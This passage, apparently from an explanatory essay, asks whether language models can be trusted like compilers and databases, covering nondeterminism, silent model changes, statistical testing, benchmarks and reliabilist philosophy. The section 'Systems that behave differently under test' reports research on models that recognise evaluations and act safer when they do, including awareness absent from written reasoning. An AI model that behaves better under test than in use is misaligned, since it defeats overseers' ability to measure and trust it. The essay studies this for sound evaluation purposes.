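Van Doren argues that giving a prompt semantics would turn it into a program, and that an outside tool would still have to check, perhaps by proof, that the model had followed it. *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* (2026) suggests a compromise in which people design a small formal language for one field, the model translates English into that language, and a validator rejects anything malformed with an error message that the model can use to correct itself. The shop could have a language for refund rules with a few terms such as the price paid,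 the days since delivery and the condition of the goods. A manager could read a rule in this language before approving it, which few managers can do with Java. However, the validator would accept a rule that allowed returns for 300 days instead of 30, and somebody would have to design and maintain the language.

### What a request leaves open

Even a coding model that never made a mistake, in the sense that its programs always worked and always fitted the request, would have to decide everything that the request didn't mention. "Write a refund function" is a fair description of any program that makes one choice from each row of this table:

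| What the request leaves open | One program | Another program |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts | Refunds the list price | Refunds what the customer paid |
| Delivery charge | Keeps it | Pays it back |
| Earlier refunds on the order | Ignores them | Subtracts them |
| Two requests at once | Uses the default isolation level | Uses Serializable and retries |
| No answer from the payment company | Sends the payment again | Stops and alerts an employee |
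| One item from a "three for 10 euros" offer | Refunds 3.34 euros | Refunds 3.33 euros |

Six choices with two options each make 64 possible programs. For a customer who bought a 50-euro jacket for 40 euros and paid 5 euros for delivery, the top two rows alone allow refunds of 40, 45, 50 or 55 euros. The shop may not always know which option it prefers. For example, if the payment company doesn't answer, sending the payment again may pay the customer twice, while stopping may leave her waiting for days.

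Requests to change existing code have the same problem. Trail of Bits notes that "add error handling" could mean checking the inputs, catching exceptions, returning error codes or writing to a log. In its more surprising example, three leading models of late 2025 each translated a C function that adds 1 to an integer into the obvious Python equivalent, and none mentioned that the two languages treat very large integers differently. Python's integers grow as needed, whereas in C the integer can overflow, which is "undefined behaviour", meaning the standard allows anything to happen.

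Trail of Bits counts the translation as a change of meaning. This is a bit harsh, because the C standard allows any behavior on overflow, including Python's. If the original had been in Java, which defines the overflow, the translation would have been plainly wrong. But the author of the C function may have relied on what one compiler did, and the code doesn't record that, so a human translator would have had to ask.

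People also leave things out of a request because they take them for granted. When Vendetect, a Trail of Bits program that detects copied code, crashed, a developer asked Anthropic's model Claude for help. Claude blamed a complicated function and rewrote it, which stopped the crash but left the program's output empty. The function had been fine, and the problem was that two of the developer's files had names differing only in a capital letter, which a Mac treats as the same name. Vendetect's tests failed, but anyone who checked only that the crash had stopped would have accepted the repair.

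Specifications also have gaps, and Parnas recommended such gaps. But the standard lists the gaps in its rule for malloc, and callers can work around them. The gaps in the refund request affect how much money people get, and the shop may not notice them until somebody complains. A human programmer would face the same gaps, and *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* argues that people discover many requirements only while building a system. But a programmer who works at the shop probably knows about the discounts. A model can generate clarifying questions or search the shop's other code if someone gives it the chance.

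Once a programmer has checked the function, the shop can keep it, and it no longer matters that the model might have written a different one. Van Doren often hears the bolder suggestion of keeping only the English description and having a model regenerate the code each time. Each new version could then settle all six questions differently.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model gives each possible next token *i* a score *z*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities using a setting called the temperature, *T*:

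P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

A high temperature evens out the token probabilities, and a low one favours the most likely tokens. At a temperature of 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead. Hosted models still give different answers to the same prompt at this setting, even though it should remove chance.

Horace He traced the cause in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025. It starts with rounding, because computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits. A machine that kept three significant digits would add 1230 and 23.4 and get 1250. Rounding means that the order of addition can affect the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost when the first sum is rounded, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives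 0.1.

Thinking Machines showed that a language model can give different results for the same input because servers process users' requests together in batches of varying size. The software divides up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch, because a division that suits a large batch would leave much of the processor idle with a small one. This changes the order of addition, and therefore the rounding. Many people had assumed the cause was that graphics processors, which do thousands of additions in parallel, combine the results in whatever order they finish. But the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a graphics processor, gave exactly the same result every time.

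So a prompt can get slightly different scores at busy and quiet hours. If the server received an identical set of requests again, it would give identical answers. In Ashby's terms, the state of the box includes other people's traffic, which no single user can observe or hold constant.

Usually the differences are too small to matter. But occasionally two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding error determines which one is chosen, and all the later text depends on that choice. Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. It produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, but in a program the near-tie might be between "less than"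 and "less than or equal to".

Thinking Machines then rewrote the routines so that they add in the same order whatever the size of the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. The change makes the model run more slowly. A test load on a smaller model took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 with the faster of two deterministic versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, an open-source program for running models on servers. One set of 50 trials gave 18 different outputs in normal mode, while every set gave only one in deterministic mode. This kind of unpredictability therefore does not come from a lack of understanding of the model, and engineers can remove it, although only whoever runs the server can switch it off.

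### Models that change behind one name

If a hosted model's answers change overnight, rounding may be the cause, or the supplier may have changed the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists the usual changes: suppliers fine-tune the model (train it a little further), edit the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's own), or quantize the model (store its weights with fewer digits to save memory). They may do this to fix a weakness or to save money. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, consider suppliers who secretly run a cheaper model than the one they charge for, or who divert requests to another model when demand is high.

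Users can hardly notice the subtler changes by reading the answers. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish a model's text from that of its own quantized version, and the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Similar classifiers can tell unrelated models apart about 98% of the time. Asking the model to identify itself doesn't help much either, since a supplier can instruct it to give a false name. *You've Changed* (2025) had more success by statistically comparing large samples of text from different dates. This method can show developers that something has changed, but not what.

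The probabilities behind the text contain much more information. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a hosted model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These fluctuate from one request to the next, so the researchers collect several readings in each of two periods and average them. If *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the averages for token *i* in the two periods, and there are *n* tokens, the difference between the periods is

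S = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

To test whether *S* is larger than chance would produce, the researchers shuffle all the readings into two random groups many times and count how often the groups differ by at least as much. In experiments on models that the researchers had altered, this test could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking a model every hour would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with 146 dollars for an earlier method that compares text.

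Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 hosted models from ten suppliers for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, a little under one per model per year. Thirty-four were in open-weight models, whose users might have expected more stability because the weights are public. None were in the 19 OpenAI models. When the researchers asked suppliers about some earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius wouldn't give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

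The true rate could be higher or lower. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and one of the 37 was probably a superficial change in how the software converts tokens into text. But the researchers counted only shifts at least 12 standard deviations above the usual level, so they probably missed smaller ones. They could also monitor only services that reveal log probabilities, which were 23% of those they reached on OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers.

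Some changes are accidents or sabotage. Chauvin and colleagues mention three occasions in 2025 when xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Other cases look more like fraud. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", resellers that offer well-known models to people who can't use the official services where they live. The researchers found 17 in use in 187 academic papers. They audited three and found evidence that some of the models weren't the ones advertised, so scientists who used these services may have published results about the wrong model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that many ways of checking a model's identity need access that users of hosted models don't have. It proposes a trusted auditor who works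 only from output that users can see.

Compilers and databases change too, but their users have more control over when, and can find out what changed. The shop's copy of GCC stays the same on its own disk until somebody there installs another. PostgreSQL's developers changed the meaning of "Serializable" in version 9.1, and the manual still tells users who want the old behaviour to request Repeatable Read. *JSR 400* (Smith, Bierman and Buckley, 2025), an edition of the Java specification, marks changes since the previous edition with vertical bars and coloured text. PostgreSQL supports versions 14 to 18 at the same time, so a cautious user can put off an upgrade for years, though not forever. However, Haldar's list of unpredictable things includes software libraries that update unexpectedly, and a firm that rents its database from a cloud company may not control when it is upgraded.

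Suppliers of language models offer something similar with pinned versions, which are names that should always refer to the same model. OpenAI's result in the monitoring study suggests that a supplier can keep this promise. When a supplier replaces a model, it can report that the new one scores higher on various tests, but it can't write the kind of note that PostgreSQL's developers wrote. It never specified how the old model would handle a refund claim that arrived a day late, so it can't tell the shop whether that has changed.

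The shop could get more control by downloading an open-weight model, keeping the file, and running it in deterministic mode on its own server. If this model decided refunds, the same claim would get the same answer in March as in January, and a programmer could replay any decision that a customer disputed. But customers rarely word their claims identically, so the shop still wouldn't know how the model would decide the next claim.

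## Testing a system from the outside

The shop could learn something about how the model will handle the next claim by testing it on old ones. Its staff know how last year's claims should have ended, so they can give the model several thousand of them and count the wrong decisions. They don't need to see the weights for this, and engineers test compilers and databases in much the same way. How well the count predicts next year's errors depends on the number of tests and on how closely the old claims resemble the new ones. The staff can calculate the effect of the number of tests, but not how close the resemblance will be.

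### What a clean run shows

Suppose the model decides all *n* of the old claims correctly. It may never make mistakes, or it may make them so rarely that none happened to turn up. If it has the same probability *p* of getting any claim wrong, and one mistake doesn't make another more likely, the probability of *n* correct decisions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the less likely such a clean run becomes. Statisticians commonly look for the value of *p* at which it would happen only 5% of the time:

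(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After *n* tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, a formula statisticians call the rule of three. To show that the model gets fewer than one claim in a thousand wrong, the shop needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. If one of them fails, the bound rises to about 1.6 in a thousand.

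| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Time at one test per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 35 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 95 years |

A model that gets one claim in a thousand wrong has a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. If the staff try 20 versions of the prompt, each with that same error rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. If they keep a version because it passed, they should test it again on claims they haven't used yet.

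### One failure in a billion

One mistake in a thousand may be good enough for refunds, but aircraft controls have to be far more reliable. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testers who ran 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure, and Butler and Finelli thought that budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

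They also examined two ways to reduce the testing needed. One is to repair each bug as it turns up, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the trend. They tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

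The other is to have three teams write the program separately and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson tested this assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and found far more shared failures than independence would allow. For very reliable versions, testers cannot show that failures are independent, because shared failures would be too rare to observe. A shop that asked three language models about each claim and followed the majority would face the same problem. The models have probably learned from much of the same text, so they may well misread the same claim.

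Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept lower targets or give up on demonstrating reliability by experiment, and that "neither option is very appealing". Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, agrees that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for critical software but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

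The argument has an exception for slow systems. If a system receives one input a month and testers can try ten inputs a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives a test time of only 16 days. Other methods may also need fewer runs than counting passes. In May 2026, Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, published a method for predicting rare failures of language models with 30 times fewer runs. That would help greatly at a failure rate of one in a million, but a test that needs 3 billion runs would still need 100 million.

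Most work that people give to language models is well within this limit. If a model gets 3% of its answers wrong, a few hundred tests will reveal it. The limit matters for rare failures that do serious harm, such as sending one customer's address to another. If a model handled a million conversations a day and did this once in a million conversations, it would happen about once a day. Ruling out that rate would take 3 million tests without a failure, and somebody would have to judge every answer. Butler and Finelli pointed out that deciding whether an answer is right often takes longer than producing it.

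### When tests don't resemble use

The rule of three assumes that the tests are a random sample of the inputs the system will receive in use, and that they are independent. If the staff write 30 claims and make 100 copies of each with the names changed, they have something closer to 30 independent tests than to 3,000.

Even a test on real claims from last year may mislead. Suppose the model pays every claim that mentions a lawyer, whatever its merits, and one claim in 10,000 mentions one. A random sample of 3,000 claims has a 74% chance of containing none of these, in which case the model may pass without an error. Then a customer explains the trick on a forum, and the following week one claim in ten mentions a lawyer. The test result was accurate for last year's claims, but the model now makes this mistake a thousand times as often.

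The refund program that the coding model wrote is much easier to test. It receives a few facts about an order, such as price, date and earlier refunds. It never reads the customer's message, so a mention of a lawyer can't affect it. A tester who knows this can concentrate on the cases where the rules change, such as days 30 and 31 of a 30-day return period. With a model that reads free text, nobody can list in advance which features of a message might matter. This is a bigger difficulty than the number of possible messages, since the number of possible C programs is also unlimited and researchers have tested compilers very thoroughly.

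### Random programs for compilers

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, built Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. Each generated program ends by printing a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of its variables. The researchers compiled the same program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums, so they didn't need to know the right answer beforehand. If two checksums differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake, and with three or more compilers the majority usually showed which.

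This works only because the C standard determines what each program should print. But the standard also has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, like the integer overflow that the three models ignored in Trail of Bits's example, and 52 cases where it lets the compiler choose. If a program's results depended on any of these, two correct compilers could produce different results, so much of Csmith's code is there to avoid generating such programs.

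Over three years, the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 compiler teams. Every compiler they tried crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. A version of GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux translated a comparison so that 1 counted as greater than 255. GCC's developers classified 25 of the bugs as release-blocking, their most urgent category.

The researchers also ran a million random programs through successive versions of GCC and LLVM. LLVM 2.4 produced wrong code in about 7.5% of the tests and LLVM 2.8 in 0.0002%. Ordinary programmers never experienced a rate near 7.5%, because Csmith deliberately combines features of C that people seldom combine. Yang and colleagues say they could make the crash rate as high as they liked by steering Csmith towards known bugs. So the percentages show that LLVM improved, but they don't estimate how often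 it fails in ordinary use. Some of the bugs did affect real work, since application developers independently reported at least eight of the mistranslations.

The compilers' own test suites had missed these bugs, although GCC's suite ran 75% of the lines in the compiler. Adding 10,000 random programs raised this by less than half a percentage point. The researchers guessed that the share of lines run is too crude a measure. A fault may appear only when the compiler applies several rules in a particular order, even if other tests have used each rule.

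One of the 11 compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved mathematically that most of its translation steps preserve a program's meaning. Csmith found six bugs that made CompCert silently produce wrong code, all in a part the proof didn't cover. Testing also exposed an omission in the developers' description of the processor, a limit on the size of a number, though the next tool in the chain caught the resulting errors. Csmith found no wrong-code errors in the proved middle part, where the other compilers had many of their bugs. By early 2011, the developers had extended the proof to more of the compiler, and about six years of processor time spent testing the newest version had found no wrong code.

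That is impressive evidence for a compiler. Voting between compilers also seems safer than Butler and Finelli's argument might suggest, since Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers make the same mistake on a test. They thought this was because different compilers represent the half-translated program in very different ways.

The shop can't test a model's refund decisions this way, because two models may disagree about a vague claim without either being wrong. But it could test generated code this way, by having two models write the refund function separately and running both versions on a million random orders. Wherever the refunds differed, the staff would have found either a bug or a question their request left open, such as whether to refund the delivery charge. The test would miss any mistake both versions shared.

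### Random transactions for databases

Kyle Kingsbury's firm Jepsen has tested more than two dozen databases and related systems since 2013 and found many faults, including lost data and out-of-date reads. For example, Jepsen (2026) found that MariaDB Galera Cluster, which keeps copies of a database on several machines, could lose transactions it had already confirmed.

In 2020 Jepsen tested PostgreSQL 12.3. Jepsen's software sent the database random transactions that read lists of numbers and added new numbers to the end of them. No number appeared twice, so the order of the numbers in a list showed the order of the additions. A checking program worked out which transactions must have come before which. If A must have come before B, and B before A, then running the transactions one at a time could not have produced the result in any order, and the database had violated the guarantee of its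 Serializable level.

PostgreSQL broke it six times in a single two-minute run. In one case, two transactions each failed to see a row that the other had inserted, which is the pattern behind the couple's double refund. The fault probably wouldn't have affected the refund program, though nobody at the shop could have known that. The fault seems to have occurred only when another transaction updated a new row at the same moment, and the program never updates rows.

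The bug had been there since 2011, when PostgreSQL introduced true serializability. PostgreSQL's developers had a large set of tests for this kind of problem, and at least one outsider had tested it too. But people had chosen the transactions in those tests by hand, each to check for a fault that somebody had thought of. Jepsen's random transactions included combinations that nobody had considered. The developers fixed the bug and added a regression test, which they rerun after later changes to make sure the bug hasn't come back.

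In *Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL 17.4*, Kingsbury (2025) tested a version that Amazon runs for its customers, with copies of the data in several locations. Violations appeared every few minutes at about 150 writing and 1,600 reading transactions a second, even though Kingsbury didn't disconnect or crash any machines. For instance, one query could show the first of two refunds but not the second, while another showed the second but not the first. AWS confirmed the behaviour in its reply, *Understanding transaction visibility in PostgreSQL clusters with read replicas*, and added that ordinary PostgreSQL clusters behave the same way and that PostgreSQL's developers had discussed the problem since at least 2013.

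Tests can also be wrong. In May 2026, Kingsbury's *Possible G2-item at SERIALIZABLE* reported that PostgreSQL 18.4 was violating its Serializable guarantee about every 20 seconds. Andrey Borodin, who works on PostgreSQL, read the test's code and noticed that it didn't request Serializable for transactions with only one operation. When Kingsbury fixed this, the violations disappeared. But while looking into the report, Borodin and others found several real gaps in PostgreSQL's checks. According to Borodin's *Possible G2 anomaly at SERIALIZABLE (SSI, doom-before-error)* (2026), the fix for these gaps was still waiting for a reviewer in August.

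Faults may remain even when a correct test finds none. Kingsbury cautions in reports on PostgreSQL that Jepsen can "prove the presence of bugs, but not their absence".

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Most tests of language models are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. The score is usually the percentage of questions a model answers correctly on one try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) argues that such tests measure how hard a problem a model can solve but reveal little about how reliably it solves easy ones.

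Kelly and colleagues' benchmark, which Google published in November 2026, has 544 questions that most people find simple. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers tested 18 models and calculated two scores besides the usual one. The first gives credit if a model succeeds at least once in several attempts, while the second requires it to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants.

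The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and given several attempts, they could solve every family of questions. But when Kelly and colleagues required consistency, the average fell to 85.8%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the highest-scoring model as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The weakest of the 18 models had a gap of 80 percentage points between the share of families it solved at least once and the share it solved consistently.

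Two models with the same average accuracy can fail in different ways. Suppose each decides 97% of the shop's claims correctly. The first has a 3% chance of error each time it decides a claim. The second is always wrong about purchases with gift cards, which make up 3% of claims, and right about everything else. If the shop submits each claim four times, the first model gets all four decisions right for about 89% of claims (0.97⁴), and the second for 97%. In general, if *pᵢ* is the probability of a correct answer to question *i*, the usual score is the average of the *pᵢ*, and the stricter score, which requires four correct answers in a row, is the average of the *pᵢ*⁴. With a usual score of 97%, the stricter score can be between about 89% and 97%.

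The second model scores better on the stricter measure, yet it fails every customer with a gift card. The shop would discover this only by breaking the results down by type of claim. It could then send gift card claims to an employee, whereas the first model's mistakes could turn up on any claim. Asking the first model several times and taking the majority answer would remove many of its errors, but none of the second's. Small error rates also compound over longer tasks. If a task has 20 steps and a model has a 97% chance of getting each one right, it completes the task without a mistake only 54% of the time.

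Kelly and colleagues' benchmark contains questions that models find unusually hard, because at least one of five earlier models had to fail each original question at least once in four tries. Its figures therefore don't measure how often models fail at everyday requests. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which matters little to a shop whose claims arrive as text. The benchmark does show that a model that can solve a problem may still fail it the next time. A tester learns almost nothing new by repeating a test on a compiler, but needs repeated tests to estimate how often a language model that picks its words partly at random will succeed.

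### Systems that behave differently under test

In the examples so far, the system could not tell a test from ordinary use, but Volkswagen's diesel cars could. American regulators measured a car's emissions in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers and followed a fixed schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's engine software detected this test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and the time since the engine started. It ran the emission controls fully during the test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

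Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the discrepancy when they drove cars fitted with portable instruments on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, and the software was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

More laboratory tests would not have helped, because even a thousand clean runs on the rollers would have put a tight upper bound on the failure rate only for the rollers, not for the road. The researchers succeeded because they tested the cars in normal driving, which gave the software nothing to detect. Volkswagen's engineers had written the rule on purpose, so anyone with full access to the code could in principle have found it.

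A language model may learn to tell tests from real requests without anyone writing such a rule or intending this, because its training text presumably contains many exam questions and descriptions of AI tests. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. The classifiers could distinguish test prompts from prompts from real use, and they correctly identified current safety tests as tests. This shows that the information is present inside the model, though not that it affects the answers.

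Models differ in how often they show such signs. RoboRhythms' *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time* (2026) reports results from Anthropic, which used a tool that turns Claude's internal activity into readable text. The text suggested that Claude had recognised a test in 26% of cases on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and in less than 1% of real conversations. Claude's written reasoning never mentioned it, so testers who read only that reasoning would have missed it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the model's safety tests, also reports more signs that the model knew it was under evaluation, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026).

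Some evidence suggests that a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed this awareness and less common when they added it. Bharadwaj summarises a study by Goodfire and the British government's AI Security Institute, which found that newer open-weight models more often write in their reasoning that they may be in a test, and that this makes them appear safer than they are. The size of the effect is still in dispute and probably varies between models.

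The rule of three is less reliable when a model recognises some of its tests, and how much less depends on which ones. Suppose the shop's model passes 3,000 tests but recognises 26% of them and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Those 780 passes are not evidence of how it treats real customers. That leaves 2,220, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.35 in 1,000. If the model recognises tests at random, the shop can easily make up for this by running more. But if it recognises every test in which a customer tries to trick it, the shop has no evidence about tricks, however many tests it runs.

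For ordinary claims, the shop can use the same approach as the researchers with the portable instruments. It can send the model real claims from last month in exactly the form in which new ones arrive, or have an employee check a random sample of live decisions every week. Because the claims are real, the model would have little evidence that it was being tested. Rare and dangerous situations are harder to test this way because there are few real examples to copy. Testers have to invent them, and an invented emergency is more likely than a complaint about a late parcel to look like a test.

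## Whether a good record justifies trust without understanding

Suppose the shop's model passes its tests and then decides refund claims for a year with few mistakes, but the staff still don't know how it decides. Some philosophers think this needn't matter, because good evidence that a system is reliable can justify believing its results. Critics object that a good average may hide rare disasters, and that people who don't understand a tool can't tell when to overrule it.

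### Computational reliabilism

In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) argued that people can be justified in trusting a reliable computer simulation without understanding how it works, a view they called computational reliabilism. They built on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. His example is an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup and you still have the machine tomorrow, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too, whereas a good cup that a bad machine made by luck gives you no reason to expect another. This is true whether or not you know how the machine works.

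Goldman's theory doesn't even require you to know that the machine is reliable, but Durán and Formanek say researchers who rely on a simulation must have reasons to think it reliable. The methods that supply those reasons must also be reliable, and they admit they can't say where this chain ends.

They list four kinds of evidence:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program correctly carries out the mathematical model behind it. Validation compares the results with measurements of the real world.
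- **Robustness.** Researchers build several different models and see whether they agree. Two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy, one tracking individual people and the other tracking movement between regional populations, agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, though they differed by 5–10% on how many people it would affect.
- **History of use.** Techniques bring with them a record of earlier successes and failures.
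- **Expert knowledge.** Experts choose the assumptions and judge whether a result is plausible.

Durán and Formanek think verification and validation are the strongest evidence, and that expert judgement alone is rather weak. None of the four kinds of evidence requires anyone to follow the computation step by step, so on their view transparency isn't necessary for trust.

In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) extends the theory to algorithms in general, including machine learning, and argues that transparency isn't sufficient either. His example is a neural network that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used about 1,850 ID photos, and the network was right about 95% of the time. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as a sign that the original result was real. Even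 if someone could show which distance between the eyes and which curve of the mouth made the network classify a man as a criminal, that wouldn't justify believing that he was one.

The network's 95% score didn't justify trusting it either. Durán objects that it had no connection to anything criminologists know about why people commit crimes. He therefore wants three types of evidence: technical performance, a basis in established knowledge, and scrutiny by other researchers and the public. A high score is only part of the evidence for technical performance.

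Durán has a point, but knowing how a system works can still give us a reason to distrust it. He mentions elsewhere a well-known classifier that told huskies from wolves partly by whether the picture showed snow. Anyone who discovered this would stop trusting it with wolves on grass, whereas testing it on more photos of wolves in snow would have made it look more reliable.

### The same evidence for a database and a language model

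The shop can look for each kind of evidence about both PostgreSQL and a language model that decides refunds, but it will find much more about PostgreSQL.

| Evidence | PostgreSQL | Language model deciding refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Testers compare its behaviour with the published rules for each isolation level | Nobody has a complete statement of the right decisions |
| Validation | Staff compare the recorded refunds with the bank's records | Staff compare its decisions with their own on old claims |
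| Robustness | Testers repeat the work on other machines and under heavy load | Staff reword a claim, or try another model, and see whether the decision changes |
| History of use | Decades, with a public record of bugs and repairs | Often months, and the supplier may change the model without notice |
| Expert knowledge | Developers can explain why a guarantee should hold | Researchers know some typical mistakes but can't explain most decisions |

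Rewording a claim is an easy and useful test, because the staff don't need to know the right answer. A customer whose kettle "arrived cracked" should get the same decision as one whose kettle "was broken when it got here". Agreement between two language models is weaker evidence, since they may make the same mistakes. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* argues that astronomers can establish the reliability of opaque methods without explaining them, but should trust them only where other methods provide independent checks. An employee who reviews a sample of claims is closer to an independent check than a second model is.

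In Goldman's example, relying on the history of use assumes that you still have the same espresso machine. If a supplier replaces its language model, last year's record describes a different model. PostgreSQL changes too, but a new version keeps most of the old code and the regression tests, so much of its record carries over. A new language model may share its predecessor's training methods, and the old record still has some value, but nobody can say in advance which behaviors have survived.

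Wide use doesn't establish a good record, either. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI in diagnosis, describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so none of them could notice the overall rate. The shop could easily make the same mistake, because customers who receive too much money seldom complain.

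### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys, whose definition of opacity many of these philosophers use, thought reliabilism was the wrong theory for neural networks. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, reports his objection from a 2020 talk. A system that is nearly always right may still make an occasional error so bad that we should stop trusting it. Humphreys called such errors "statistically insignificant but serious".

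Durán's example is face recognition in criminal investigations. Suppose the software has correctly identified 9,999 suspects and then places an innocent woman at the scene of a crime. It has still been right 99.99% of the time, so a reliabilist who looks only at the rate has no reason to change their mind about trusting it, though Humphreys would say they should.

Durán notes that Humphreys gave no rule for telling serious errors from ordinary ones. An error might be serious because of the harm it does, and then a little arithmetic supports Humphreys. If error *i* has probability *pᵢ* and costs *cᵢ*, the expected cost of a decision is

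C = Σᵢ pᵢcᵢ

Suppose one model gets 3% of refund claims wrong, by 20 euros each time. Its mistakes cost the shop an average of 60 cents per claim. A second model gets only one claim in 10,000 wrong, but pays out 50,000 euros on it instead of 50. Its mistakes cost about 5 euros per claim, more than eight times as much, even though it is the more accurate model.

An error might also be serious because of how absurd it is. If a tax adviser with a spotless record suddenly asks what VAT is, her clients will start to doubt her other advice. Humphreys seems to have had something like this in mind when he said such errors can undermine our belief that an agent "truly knows what they are talking about".

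Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept much of computational reliabilism but argue that it needs a threshold that rises with the stakes. They borrow an example in which you drive past a crowded bank on a Friday and decide to come back on Saturday, because you remember that it's open then. If a delay would cost you a small fine, your memory is good enough. If a delay would be disastrous, you should check the opening hours. On this view, a model with the same error rate on both tasks could be reliable enough to sort complaints by topic but not to decide them.

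Durán's reply to Humphreys begins by separating random errors from systematic ones. If the software makes a grave error but doesn't repeat it under the same conditions, the cause may have been a passing fault, and he thinks we can put it down to bad luck and go on trusting the software. If the error comes back, it is probably systematic, and the right response depends on what was wrong with the evidence of reliability:

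- It may not cover the current conditions. Face recognition that works on bare faces may fail on people in surgical masks, so we should suspend our trust for masked faces until someone fixes the problem.
- It may be evidence of the wrong kind, as with the criminal-face network. Then we have to replace it with better evidence, which may show that the software was never reliable.
- Something may be missing from it. NarxCare, a program that assesses patients' risk of drug misuse, flagged a woman because the prescriptions for her pets were in her name. Durán thinks other people have to catch such errors, for example by checking a patient's history before acting on a serious accusation.

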